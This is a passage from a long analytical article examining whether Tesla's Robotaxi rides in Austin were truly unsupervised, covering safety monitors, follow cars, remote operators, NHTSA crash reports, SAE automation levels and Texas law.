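A monitor in the passenger seat could stop the car, but had no pedals and could at best reach across for the steering wheel. Stopping is not always enough. In Lee's video, the truck kept reversing toward the stationary Tesla, and many viewers pointed out that a human driver would have backed out of its way. A monitor presumably had to change seats to drive the car properly. Futurism reported that, within days of the launch, a monitor took over a car that had just dropped off a passenger, apparently by changing seats. Electrek (2025) argued that Tesla had chosen the passenger seat for appearances. It also argued, and this is hard to dispute, that a supervisor in the driver's seat would have more ways to correct a mistake.

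On 1 September 2025, Tesla extended the service to highways and began putting monitors behind the wheel. In an X post quoted by ArenaEV, the company said they sat there "only" for "trips that involve highway driving". Later accounts often omitted that condition, including Gizmodo's report of Moss's 42 rides in January 2026. But in his own post, which Gizmodo reproduced, Moss called the last of them the "5th ride in a row" with the supervisor in the driver's seat. This implies that the supervisor sat elsewhere on an earlier ride, so monitors were apparently still using both seats seven months after the launch.

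The change also coincided with a new Texas law that set stricter requirements for cars operating without human oversight. Electrek's *Tesla moves ‘Robotaxi’ safety monitor from passenger to driver’s seat* suggested that Tesla put a person behind the wheel to avoid those requirements. If that were the main reason, Tesla would probably have moved the monitors on every trip, but Moss's post suggests that it didn't.

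*Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduced the 17 crash descriptions Tesla filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that collects crash reports on automated vehicles. Tesla recorded a monitor aboard in all 17 cases but did not specify the seat. Two of the crashes happened while a remote operator was driving. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* placed the monitor behind the wheel in both, while *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes* placed the monitor in the passenger seat in both. The passenger seat is almost certainly right for the July 2025 crash, because Tesla had not yet started putting monitors in the driver's seat. In the January 2026 crash, the monitor could have been in either seat.

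### What monitors caught and what they missed

Monitors were supposed to watch how the software drove and take over if necessary, according to Gizmodo's *Tesla Makes a Huge Move to Appease Regulators*. At the launch, they also checked the rider's identity. It is less clear when they were supposed to take over, and the best evidence is what they did in practice.

The monitors stepped in when a collision looked close, as with the UPS truck and at the rail crossing in July 2025. They were less consistent about faults that were only annoying. InsideEVs described a Robotaxi that kept circling a parking lot while the monitor in the front passenger seat did nothing. On the sixth loop the customer called support, and a second support agent stopped the car one lap later. In other cases the monitor asked for remote help when a car was stuck, including before both crashes that happened while a remote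 operator was driving, according to Electrek (2026).

Monitors also missed hazards or reacted too late. Carrier Management (2025) reported that in the first week, a Robotaxi signaling left went straight ahead into a lane meant for oncoming traffic and stayed there for about six seconds. In seven of the 17 crashes in Alvarez's list, the car was driving itself when it hit or scraped something, such as a wooden pole, a metal chain or the side of a parked tow truck. Most of these happened at very low speed, and a monitor may have had little chance of preventing some of them, such as one involving a dog that ran into the road.

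Crashes that monitors prevent are harder to count because they don't appear in crash reports. Electrek noted in 2025 that there was no data on how often monitors prevented crashes. Without that data, outsiders can't work out how many more crashes to expect once the monitors leave. Removing the monitors would make little difference if they stepped in once a month across the fleet, but it would be reckless if they stepped in every day.

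### What changes when the monitor leaves

The most obvious loss without a monitor in the car is reaction time. A car at 30 mph covers 44 feet every second, and a monitor with a finger on a button can begin stopping it almost as soon as the danger is visible. A remote worker can do that only if they are already watching that car, and Tesla told Senator Markey that its remote staff wait for requests.

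The remaining faults are those the software doesn't detect. The car that failed to recognize the UPS truck would not have requested help. The monitor was useful in that case because the monitor didn't need an alert from the car.

With nobody in the front seats, the passenger is the only person aboard who can react. At the launch, according to Engadget, riders had buttons to make the car pull over or stop in its lane, much the same command that the monitor used to avoid the truck. But a passenger in the back has a worse view of the road, may be looking at a phone, and hasn't agreed to supervise the car. Climbing into the front wouldn't help much either. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* relayed a report that the car ignores a passenger who pulls on the steering wheel.

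Removing the safety monitor also leaves a passenger who is ill, frightened or hurt in a crash without the one Tesla employee who could help in person. Remote support can talk to them and call an ambulance, but it can't open a jammed door.

### The follow cars of January 2026

A following car can partly make up for the lack of a safety monitor in the Robotaxi. On 22 January 2026, the day Musk announced the first rides without a monitor, Tesla enthusiast Joe Tegtmeyer posted videos from Austin, where he had taken one of the rides alone in the back seat. His footage also showed two Robotaxis, each with a black Tesla close behind, according to Electrek's *Tesla didn’t remove the Robotaxi ‘safety monitor’* (2026). BGR quoted Tegtmeyer pointing out a "chase car" in the video and adding, "I think they're using that for validation."

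Several outlets reported the follow cars within days, but they were largely repeating Tegtmeyer. *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars* (Hurd, 2026) credited Electrek for the story and linked to the same video. Electrek wrote that all the cars spotted without a monitor had a Tesla behind them, and ArenaEV wrote that "every single one" did, but the footage they cited showed two such cars. Tegtmeyer is still a good witness to those two, since he was a fan celebrating his first unsupervised ride and had no obvious reason to invent a detail that spoiled it.

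His footage is much weaker evidence about what the people in the black Teslas could do. Electrek thought they were "undoubtedly" monitors who were ready to intervene, and ArenaEV wrote that they could help or stop the Robotaxi. Neither cited evidence that they had a control for doing so. Tegtmeyer instead guessed "validation", which could simply mean following the car to record how well it drove. BGR noted that nobody had officially confirmed what the second car was for.

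If the staff in following cars had a wireless stop button, they could have done roughly what a monitor in the passenger seat did, but with a poorer view. At 30 mph, a car following two seconds behind is 88 feet back, and the Robotaxi blocks part of the road ahead. The staff would probably have seen the Robotaxi drift into the oncoming lane as clearly as anyone aboard, but they could easily have missed a truck reversing toward its front bumper. They could also have lost the Robotaxi at a traffic light.

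Without such a button, they could not have prevented a crash that was seconds away. They could have called the remote desk, shielded a stopped Robotaxi from traffic behind, or reached a stranded passenger within about a minute. They could also have driven a stuck car away if Tesla let its employees unlock the controls. These actions mostly help after something has gone wrong.

A reader commenting on Electrek's article argued that unless the follow car carried two people, one person had to supervise two cars at once. If both cars were running Tesla's software, they might also make the same mistake on the same stretch of road at nearly the same moment, and the person would have to correct their own car first. None of the reports established how many people were in each follow car or whether it was driving itself.

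Tesla's only known explanation came from Musk on an earnings call on 28 January. According to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Tesla Q4 2025 Earnings Report* (2026), he said that "as of maybe yesterday or so" there was no longer a chase car, and that "no one's following the car in Austin". This confirmed that Tesla had been using chase cars, but Musk did not explain what their staff could do. Gizmodo had asked Tesla whether any unsupervised rides involved a chase car and had no answer when it published that night.

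If Musk was right, the follow cars continued for about five days after the announcement. Outsiders had little chance to check the end date. Moss, who was probably trying harder than anyone to find a car without a monitor, had taken 54 rides by that night and hadn't found one. Hurd had expected the follow cars to stay for as long as the software needed human help, which would have been much longer than five days.

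No later sighting appears to contradict Musk. Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut* later said that the cars "might still get tailed", but this was a suspicion, not a sighting. At the end of March, Electrek's *Tesla expands unsupervised ‘Robotaxi’ area in Austin* (2026) put the number of cars without monitors at four to eight and described them as remotely supervised. Electrek had made much of the follow cars in January, so it would probably have mentioned them again if it had known of any.

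### Whether anyone was following in August

Nobody appears to have reported seeing a follow car in Austin in August 2026 or checking for one, so the lack of sightings does not show that the Robotaxis drove without one.

A rider's log would tend to miss following cars. Robotaxi Tracker's form for manual entries has no field for them, and automatic logging is even less likely to help because a phone app has no view through the rear window. Riders mostly face forward, and black Teslas are common in Austin, so a passenger would have to watch one through several turns to identify it as a follow car. In January, SlashGear's *This City Is Letting Tesla's Robotaxis Drive Unsupervised* described a 14-minute video shot inside a Robotaxi that, at face value, showed what Tesla had announced. Tegtmeyer's footage was more revealing because it also showed Robotaxis from the outside.

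The lack of reports of follow cars in August is still some evidence that Tesla wasn't routinely using them. In January a fan noticed follow cars on the first day, when there were only a few to notice. By August there were far more rides, and skeptical journalists knew what to look for. Routinely using follow cars across the fleet would also have been an odd choice for Tesla, because each Robotaxi would have needed a second car and at least one employee, the same minimum staffing as with a monitor aboard. Tesla might accept that cost for a handful of cars over a few days, especially when its shares rose by more than 4% on the January announcement, but it is much harder to see why it would do so for 54 cars over two weeks.

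Occasional use is more plausible, such as when Tesla was testing new software or an unfamiliar part of the city. The company was still using staff to watch over tests that summer. Curry (2026), in *Elon Musk's Driverless Cybercab Finally Hits Public Roads*, described a Cybercab test in Austin around the start of July with what appeared to be a safety rider in the right-hand seat. That was a test of a new model, so it does not contradict McKanna's count of passenger rides.

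People on the sidewalk could have checked for follow cars better than riders could. If half of all Robotaxi trips had a follow car, the chance of seeing none in ten randomly chosen trips would be about one in a thousand. To rule out follow cars on a tenth of trips at the 95% confidence level, observers would need to see 29 randomly chosen trips without one. They would have to film long enough to tell a follow car from ordinary traffic, but a few volunteers could do this in a weekend.

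Someone outside the car may still be watching it when nobody is in the front seats. The cars that Tegtmeyer filmed in January had a Tesla employee a few car lengths behind them, but they were still "unsupervised" in the usual sense of the word, which The Texas Tribune (2026) also used in September. The person watching may also be much farther away, and may even drive the car. In July 2026, Electrek reported that Tesla had told NHTSA that somebody outside the car was driving a Robotaxi when it crashed in Houston.

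## Remote assistance and remote driving

A rider in the Houston car that crashed in May 2026 would have seen nobody at the wheel, but someone was driving it remotely. So the third premise of the August claim, that nobody supervised the cars from a following car or a remote desk, also depends on what Tesla's remote staff do and how often.

In remote assistance, a person outside the car answers the software's requests or gives it instructions, but the software still drives. In remote driving, also called teleoperation, that person controls the car's movement directly. Staff could also watch a car's cameras for the whole ride and act only if something went wrong, which would be the closest to the safety monitor's old job.

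### What Tesla's remote operators can do

The fullest account of Tesla's remote operations is its 26 March 2026 letter to Senator Markey, signed by Karen Steakley, the company's director of public policy. A rider who asks for help can talk to the operator over two-way audio.

When the ADS sends a request for help, the operator can advise it, change the car's path, or set a new destination or waypoint. The operator can also lock or unlock the doors, reboot the system, or "nudge" the car, which means moving it a short distance forward or backward at low speed.

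Tesla reserves direct control for "rare cases" in which everything else has failed. An operator can take over only at 2 mph or less, and can then drive at up to 10 mph if the ADS grants access. Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla wrote that direct control starts only from a standstill, which is slightly stricter. The system also checks the connection and the car's condition before it accepts a command. Tesla says it has this option to get a car out of an awkward position without waiting for a first responder or employee to reach it.

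These tools are for cars that are stuck. An operator who can take over only at 2 mph can't take control of a car that is heading for a truck at 30 mph. Tesla's list doesn't include a command to stop a moving car, though the list only gives examples, so such a command may exist. But as Tesla describes it, a remote operator is a poor substitute for a monitor with a finger on the "Stop In Lane" button.

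Operators in Austin and Palo Alto watch a queue of help requests, and internal software assigns operators to cars. The Palo Alto staff back up the Austin service. If operators connect only when assigned, as Tesla wrote, no remote operator is watching a car that hasn't sent a help request.

Giving a senator a false written answer would be risky, so the letter deserves some weight. But it describes the desk in March, when Electrek counted only four to eight cars without monitors. Tesla could have watched its cars more closely as the last monitors left, or less closely as it gained confidence, and it has published nothing to show which.

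Electrek has argued that there is "substantial evidence" that Tesla relies heavily on remote monitoring. It cited its own pre-launch reporting, which predicted a lot of teleoperation, and a photo Tesla released of the Robotaxi control room, in which steering wheels are visible. The steering wheels are consistent with the letter's account of operators sometimes driving the cars. The photo doesn't show how often operators use them, or whether anyone watches cars that are driving normally.

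### What the other companies told Markey

Tesla was the only one of the seven companies to tell Markey that its staff drive cars remotely. Interiano wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026) that Aurora designed its self-driving trucks so that nobody can steer, brake or accelerate them from outside. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox also replied that their staff only give guidance, which the software can reject. Waymo comes closer to remote driving with a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph. Waymo told Markey that its staff had never used it outside training, according to *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Interaksyon. Tesla's queue is more typical of the industry. Waymo's agents also wait for requests, and Waymo wrote that they don't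 passively monitor cars. Zoox, however, wrote that its remote staff do monitor its robotaxis but give guidance only on request.

### How often staff intervene, and how many cars each one covers

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares the companies' replies. Its main finding is that all seven refused to say how often remote staff intervene. Tesla also skipped the questions about connection delays, crashes in which remote help played a part, and internal policies such as the number of cars per operator. Waymo and May Mobility also withheld their intervention rates, crash details and internal policies, treating them as confidential.

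The intervention rate would show how much the software depends on people. The existence of a remote desk shows little about this, because all seven companies have one. If each of the 54 cars in McKanna's log gave five rides a day, the same guess as before, the fleet gave 270 rides a day. The desk would handle five or six requests a day if one ride in 50 needed help, and 810 if every ride needed help three times. A passenger might not notice the difference, and Robotaxi Tracker would log the rides the same way in both cases.

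A count of requests could mislead, though. Waymo told Markey that its software resolves most of its requests before an agent answers, so a cautious system that sends many requests may need people less than its count suggests. May Mobility objected that companies don't measure these sessions in a standard way. A better figure would be the share of rides on which a person changed what the car did. Markey had asked for a similar figure, the proportion of sessions in which human input altered the driving plan, but no company gave it.

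The number of cars per operator would show whether operators could watch cars that hadn't requested help. Waymo reported about 70 agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, a rough minimum of 43 vehicles per agent, though some of those vehicles would have been parked or charging. Seventy agents around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo was giving more than 400,000 paid trips a week. Even if the agents never took a break, they had less than two minutes per trip, so they can't have been watching most rides one at a time.

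Tesla gave no headcount, so the same calculation is impossible for its cars. At Waymo's ratio, one or two operators would have been enough for the 54 cars. With ten, each could have paid partial attention to five or six cars. With 54 on duty, Tesla could have had a person watching every car for its whole trip, and the August claim would mean much less. As with follow cars, having one operator per car would save nothing over leaving the monitors in their seats, but Tesla might have accepted that for a while to show cars without monitors inside.

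Both numbers are needed. A small staff would rule out constant one-to-one watching, but it would not prove that the software rarely needed help, because even 810 requests a day, at three minutes each, would occupy fewer than two people on average.

Markey's staff considered Tesla's silence on the intervention rate "especially concerning" because Tesla's operators can drive the cars and because the company has a history of misleading names, such as "Full Self-Driving" for software that requires human supervision. The first reason is stronger, because a remote driver's error moves the car directly, while the software can check a suggestion before acting on it. The name is a reason to distrust Tesla's descriptions, but it isn't evidence of what the remote operators do.

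That check can fail too. Markey's staff cited a National Transportation Safety Board investigation, which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. So a remote assistant can cause a dangerous maneuver even at a company that never drives its cars remotely.

Tesla and Aurora were among the companies that did not report average or worst-case latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the remote operator. Companies that did report averages gave one-way figures from 100 milliseconds to at least 300. Markey's staff cited research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, a car travels about 4.4 feet in that time, and the operator's command still has to travel back. The low speed keeps the likely damage small, but a car can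 easily hit a fence within that distance.

### The crashes under remote driving

Before Steakley signed the letter, Tesla's operators had crashed two Robotaxis in Austin while driving them remotely. Markey had asked specifically about such crashes. The public learned of both in May 2026, when Tesla stopped redacting the descriptions in its crash reports to NHTSA.

In July 2025, a Robotaxi stopped on a street and wouldn't move forward, so the safety monitor asked for help. A remote operator took control, gradually sped up and steered toward the left side of the street. The car then went "up the curb and made contact with a metal fence", according to the filing quoted in *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026). It was traveling at 8 mph. The monitor had minor injuries but didn't go to the hospital, according to *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes*.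 Engadget reported that no passengers were aboard.

Before the January 2026 crash, the monitor also asked for help, this time with navigation. The operator took over and drove straight into a temporary barricade at a construction site at 9 mph, scraping the front left fender and tire. The car again carried a monitor and no passenger, and Tesla reported no injuries.

Both speeds are below the 10 mph limit in Tesla's letter. But in both cases the monitor requested help, while the letter mentions requests only from the ADS and the rider. Without a monitor, either the software has to detect that the car is stuck or the rider has to call for help. The monitors may therefore have compensated for software that didn't always request help when it was needed.

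The car in the May 2026 Houston crash had no monitor. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* reports that the Model Y had stopped on a dead-end residential road and needed help getting out. While a remote operator was helping it, the car went onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at 2 mph. Tesla described the stump as hidden. The crash injured nobody, and the car didn't need a tow.

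Tesla entered "Remote (Commercial / Test)" as the driver type, which it had not done in any earlier report. That implies there was no monitor aboard. Electrek did not say whether there was a passenger. It is also slightly unclear whether the operator was steering the car or sending it nudges. Tesla wrote that the ADS "was being supported remotely" when the car left the road, and at 2 mph nudges are possible. But the driver type suggests direct control, and Electrek counted it as such.

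Electrek pointed out that "every remote intervention that has appeared in a crash report ended in a collision", but NHTSA's data leave out successful interventions, so they can't show how risky remote driving is or how often it happens. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, reported that the number of crashes involving remote driving had risen to five by November. Five crashes would imply about 500 remote drives if one in a hundred ends in a reportable crash, or about 50 if one in ten does, and Tesla's "rare cases" could describe either number.

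Motorhead found that in four of the five crashes the car had stopped or couldn't continue before the operator took control, and that the description of the fifth gives no reason for the takeover. This fits Tesla's account of remote driving as a way to rescue stuck cars. None of the five descriptions mentions an operator intervening to stop a car that was driving itself into danger. But an emergency stop that prevented a crash wouldn't appear in a crash report, so this is only weak evidence that nobody was watching.

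Some robotaxi companies do not routinely use remote driving. Motorhead reviewed more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox had filed since 2021 and found none in which a remote operator was driving. Those companies have driven far more than Tesla, so the absence of such crashes is unlikely to be luck.

### Engadget's sentence about remote drivers

In the August article, Bonk warned that Tesla "isn't beyond smoke and mirrors". As an example, Bonk wrote that it had come out earlier in the year that some rides "that appeared to be unsupervised were actually connected to remote human drivers". Bonk didn't identify the rides.

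The most likely basis is Tesla's letter, which Engadget had covered under a headline saying that humans "sometimes" drive the Robotaxis remotely. In the letter, Tesla confirms that operators may drive the cars, but it doesn't mention any particular ride or say that an operator had ever driven a car with no monitor in it.

The crashes disclosed in May don't fit Bonk's description either. Remote operators were driving, but neither car had a passenger, and both had a safety monitor in a front seat, so nobody looking inside would have thought the cars were unsupervised.

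The Houston crash is a much better match, because the car apparently had no monitor and Tesla itself reported a remote driver. Electrek's story came out in July, so Bonk could have had it in mind. But the crash involved a single car in another city, and the car may not have been carrying anyone. Three of the five crashes in Motorhead's count, including the one in Houston, happened after Tesla began removing monitors in January, but the other two of those three came to light too late to support what Bonk wrote in August.

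The sentence is therefore right that remote driving was real and that an empty front seat doesn't rule it out. But it goes too far in suggesting that a person at a desk was secretly driving the car during rides. Remote operators were limited to 10 mph, so they could hardly have driven a passenger across Austin without the passenger noticing. The documents support only the narrower claim that Tesla's operators sometimes take over a stuck car, including one with no monitor aboard.

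The charge of "smoke and mirrors" is partly fair. Tesla kept its crash descriptions secret for about a year, while other companies with automated cars published theirs, and it did not answer a senator's question about such crashes. That is a good reason not to take its account of the remote desk on trust, but it doesn't show that anyone was driving the cars on the 170 rides in McKanna's log.

### The bollard video

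The video of a Robotaxi driving through plastic posts shows how little a passenger can tell about the remote operators. A user called bladerskb, who regularly films rides in Tesla's driverless cars in Texas, posted it on Reddit on 17 August, near the end of McKanna's fortnight. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ rams through bollards weeks after ‘impeccable’ claim* (2026) reports that the rider filmed from the front passenger seat and nobody was in the driver's seat, which rules out a monitor in the front of the car.

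At the corner of an intersection, the Model Y had turned into a triangular pocket that flexible plastic posts close off to traffic. It stopped, crept forward, backed up, crept forward again and waited. Then it pushed through the posts with an audible thunk and drove on. Nobody was hurt. Carscoops' *A Tesla Robotaxi Got Boxed In By Bollards* (2026) described the last move as an attempt to squeeze between two of the posts. Potter, in *Tesla Robotaxi Pushes Through Austin Bollards*, noted that passengers were aboard.

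The posts had been visible on Street View since at least February 2024. Electrek argued that the car clearly detected them, since it stopped for them several times, but that it mistook the pocket for a turning lane and then failed to back out.

This is the kind of situation for which Tesla has a remote desk, but whether an operator took part is unknown. Electrek, The Next Web and TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards* all raised the question, and none could answer it from the video. At least three explanations fit:

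- The software did everything itself. It tried to reverse out, failed, and eventually treated the gap between the posts as passable.
- The software asked for help, and an operator approved a path through the posts or nudged the car forward.
- An operator took direct control and drove through them.

The car's movements don't show whether a remote operator was involved. It crept forward, backed up and crept forward again, which could have been a series of nudges from an operator or the car turning itself around in a tight space. The wait before the final push could have been the time an operator took to answer, since Carscoops put it at several seconds and Waymo told Markey that its agents reply in seconds on average. It could equally have been the software planning its next move.

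If no operator was involved, the incident would most strongly support the claim that nobody was supervising the car, but it would also reflect most poorly on the software. Electrek worried that a car willing to push through plastic posts might do the same with concrete ones. A person watching the camera feed, however, could have recognized that the posts were flexible and decided that driving over them was the quickest way out. That would still be a bad decision, but it would be weaker evidence of how the car behaves on its own.

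A reader's comment on Electrek's article is weak evidence that nobody was watching remotely before the car got stuck. The reader estimated from a map that the car must have driven about a quarter of a mile along a shoulder painted with diagonal stripes to reach that spot, which would have given a remote operator time to notice. But the route is a guess, and an operator might have seen the car on the shoulder and had no way to correct it at that speed.

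Tesla told Markey that it logs every remote action throughout a session, so it could answer the question in minutes. A crash report to NHTSA, if Tesla filed one, might also help, but only if it included a clear description. Motorhead found that in all five crashes with a remote driver, Tesla reported its automated system as "verified engaged", and that in two of them the driver-type entry did not mention a remote operator. A report that listed the system as engaged when the car hit the posts would not rule out a remote driver in Austin or Palo Alto.

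## What "unsupervised" and "fully autonomous" mean

When a Robotaxi drove through the plastic posts in Austin, the ride was "unsupervised" in the usual sense, even if someone in an office had approved the maneuver. The fourth premise of the August claim is that such a service is also "fully autonomous". Engineers, Texas lawmakers and Tesla define that term differently, and whether the service qualifies depends on which definition is used.

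### The driving task and the levels

The standard engineering definitions come from SAE International, an association of engineers and technical experts. Its standard J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Texas law relies on the edition of April 2021, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which builds the levels from three ideas:

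- The **dynamic driving task** is what a driver does from moment to moment in traffic: steering, braking, accelerating, watching for hazards, responding to them, planning maneuvers and signaling. Choosing the destination and waypoints is not part of it.
- The **fallback** is the response when the system fails or the car leaves the conditions it was built for. Either a person takes over the driving, or the car reaches a "minimal risk condition", which is a stable stop, on the shoulder if possible and in its lane if not.
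- The **operational design domain** is the set of conditions the system was built for, such as an area, a type of road, the weather or the time of day.

At Level 2, the software steers and controls the speed, but a driver has to watch the road and correct its mistakes immediately. At Level 3, the software does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. At Level 4, the software also handles the situations in which a Level 3 system would need a person to take over, so nobody has to watch the road or be ready to drive as long as the car stays within the conditions it was designed for. At Level 5, the software can drive wherever a typical human driver could.

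Robotaxi runs only inside a mapped service area, so it can be Level 4 at most. SAE International reserves the term "full driving automation" for Level 5 and rejects "fully automated" for a Level 4 car confined to a city center. Engadget's "fully autonomously" would be wrong for Waymo as well as Tesla under a strict reading of SAE's terms.

The manufacturer assigns a car's level based on what the system was designed to do rather than how well it does it, so no outside test can establish the level. A Level 4 design is still Level 4 when a test driver sits in the car to catch its mistakes. This gives some support to Tesla's description of the service as "fully autonomous" while every car still had a monitor. It also means McKanna's count of empty front seats is not evidence about the level.

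SAE International published a new edition of the standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), on 20 September, a month after the August report. Its short description of Level 4 is automated driving under defined conditions, "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". This wording is clearer, and it allows human driving for other reasons, such as freeing a car that has already stopped safely.

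### Where remote assistance ends and remote driving begins

SAE International distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving by who performs the driving task. A remote assistant must leave that task entirely to the software. In one example from its standard, a car stops for an object in its lane. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed.

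Under the standard, anyone who performs even part of the driving task in real time is a remote driver, and remote driving does not count as automation, whatever the software did before and after. A remote driver also watches for hazards and can overrule the software's steering and speed.

Tesla's low-speed "nudge" resembles advice if the software checks for obstacles and can refuse the command, but it is remote driving over a few feet if the operator has to do the checking. Tesla's description of the command doesn't make clear which it is.

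Even SAE's bag example is ambiguous. *Taxonomy on Remote Human Input Systems* (2021), an academic paper that builds on the SAE definitions, points out that classifying objects is part of the driving task, which the software is supposed to perform itself. On that reading, a remote assistant may recognize the bag but may not tell the car what it is. The assistant in SAE's example follows this rule by sending only an instruction to proceed, but the car still moves because a person identified the object.

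### What Texas requires

Texas law borrows SAE's levels but applies a simpler test: whether there is a human driver in the car. *S.B. No. 2807*, which the Texas Legislature passed in 2025, defines an automated motor vehicle as one whose system can operate at Level 4 or 5. A "human driver" is a natural person in that vehicle who controls all or part of the driving task.

While the automated driving system is engaged, it is legally the car's operator. Any traffic citation goes to the company that holds the state's authorization, or to the car's owner if no company holds one. A Texas Department of Motor Vehicles handout for police instead describes the operator as whoever causes the system to engage. The statute's wording should prevail, but Tesla is answerable for a Robotaxi under either version.

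The City of Austin saw that the rules might not clearly cover remotely driven cars, so it asked the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles to specify that "without a human driver" means without one present in the vehicle. In *Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025), the department declined because it thought the statute already made clear that a remote operator, who is not in the vehicle, is not a human driver. But it also wrote that a car doesn't qualify as an automated motor vehicle unless its system can operate at Level 4 or 5 without human intervention, which excludes cars that can only be driven remotely.

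The Act took effect on 1 September 2025 and the department's rules on 27 February 2026, but companies did not have to comply until 28 May 2026. Since then, a company that carries passengers commercially without a human driver has needed the department's authorization. It must also give the Texas Department of Public Safety a plan for how emergency workers should deal with its cars. Operating without either is a misdemeanor, and each day counts as a separate offense.

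To get the authorization, Tesla had to list the identification number, year, make and model of each car. It also had to provide a signed statement, from itself as operator or manufacturer, that each car:

- can comply with traffic law;
- has a recording device;
- has an automated driving system that complies with federal law;
- can reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails;
- is registered and titled in Texas;
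- has the required insurance.

Finally, Tesla had to certify that it had submitted the emergency plan. The plan must explain how to contact a "fleet support specialist" who is available whenever the car is operating, so Texas lawmakers evidently expected driverless cars to have human support.

None of this covers safety monitors, the number of remote staff or how often they intervene. The department also told Austin that it has no power to make applicants disclose their SAE level or report major changes to their operational design domain. Tesla could list a car as automated and still put a monitor in it, so an authorization neither confirms nor contradicts the August count.

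The Level 4 label is also weaker than some coverage suggested. Tesla assessed the Cybercab itself and declared it Level 4, according to the Chinese column *特斯拉获L4级自动驾驶认证，技术真的达到标准了吗？* ("Tesla Gets Level 4 Self-Driving Certification. Does the Technology Really Meet the Standard?") (驾驶美学, 2026). The column fairly adds that American carmakers routinely certify their own compliance with federal safety standards. Readers may still take "certified" to mean that a state examiner tested the car, but Texas doesn't send examiners to do this.

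### Whether Texas has a permitting regime

The Next Web attributed Tesla's early start in Austin partly to Texas having "no permitting regime comparable" to Nevada's. Texas did have a permitting regime by August, but it was roughly true that it had none in January, when Tesla began its rides without monitors. According to the Texas Legislature's analysis of the 2025 bill, the earlier law had barred state agencies from regulating automated vehicles. The new authorization was not yet compulsory in January. The Texas DMV opened its application system only in April, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles* (2026).

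The claim is accurate with the word "comparable" in it. The Texas department must approve any application that meets the requirements. The authorization is free and never expires, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. The department can suspend or restrict it if a car is unsafe and endangers the public, meaning that its operation has caused or is likely to cause serious bodily injury, but the company first gets a period to fix the problem. However, the department may suspend an authorization immediately if the holder fails to update its documents.

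Nevada regulators decide more in advance. They approve the operational design domain and set a maximum fleet size, and companies need separate permission to serve the Las Vegas airport. On 20 August, the day of the Engadget report, Nevada's commissioners authorized Tesla to run up to 5,000 cars in its first year, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026). The Next Web's report that the state granted Tesla 10 cars after a request for 5,000 therefore needs correcting, though it may describe an earlier decision.

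### Where Tesla's "unsupervised" comes from

Tesla sells private buyers a driver-assistance product called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). 驾驶美学 notes that it is Level 2, so the owner has to watch the road the whole time. Tesla uses "unsupervised" to mean that the car drives with nobody in it responsible for watching the road.

In a private car, this contrast is clear because the only likely supervisor is the person behind the wheel. Once that person is allowed to stop watching, nobody is supervising. Tesla then applied the word "unsupervised" to a fleet that could also be supervised by remote operators and, for a few days in January, by people in follow cars.

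SAE International defines "supervise" as monitoring the system's driving and responding when it does something wrong, regardless of where the person is. An operator who responds only when the car sends a request for help isn't supervising under this definition. But an operator in Palo Alto who watches the car continuously, ready to press a stop button, is doing most of what the definition requires.

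Tesla's two terms are at least compatible. In its letter to Senator Markey, Tesla seems to use "fully autonomous" to describe the software's design, writing that the software can handle the driving task "without the need for remote assistance". "Unsupervised" describes who is in the car. The same Model Y can be Level 2 when a customer owns it and Level 4 in the Robotaxi fleet, because SAE's levels apply to the feature in use, not to the vehicle.

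### Five rides with empty front seats

Suppose five people each ride across Austin in the back of a Robotaxi with nobody in the front seats. Tesla has declared the software in all five cars to be Level 4, but people outside the car are involved differently in each ride. The riders would probably all log the same thing.

| What happens outside the car | Unsupervised to the rider? | Level 4 under SAE? | No human driver under Texas law? |
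|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody contacts the car | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An operator answers one question | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An operator moves the stuck car at 5 mph | Yes | Yes, if the software had already brought it to a safe stop | Yes |
| An operator watches live with a stop button | Yes | Only if the software is designed to manage without the watcher | Yes |
| A staffed car follows | Yes | Yes, if its staff only observe; with a stop button, the same condition applies as for the live watcher | Yes |

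The ride with no outside contact is the simplest case, but even here, classifying the system as Level 4 relies on Tesla's own claims, because one successful trip doesn't show what the software would have done if a camera had failed.

Answering a question is ordinary remote assistance. It would stop being so if the operator took over the steering or the brakes.

When a remote operator moves the stuck car at 5 mph, which is within the limit Tesla gave Markey, the operator is driving. Whether the car still counts as Level 4 depends on what the software did first. In a similar example from SAE International, a Level 4 delivery vehicle breaks down, parks itself at the roadside, and returns to its yard under a remote driver. It remains Level 4 because the software had dealt with the danger before the remote driver took over. If the software relies on a remote person to perform the fallback, even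 occasionally, the standard classes it as Level 3. The Texas Act makes the system the operator while it is engaged, but the Act's chapter on automated vehicles doesn't name an operator while a remote person is driving.

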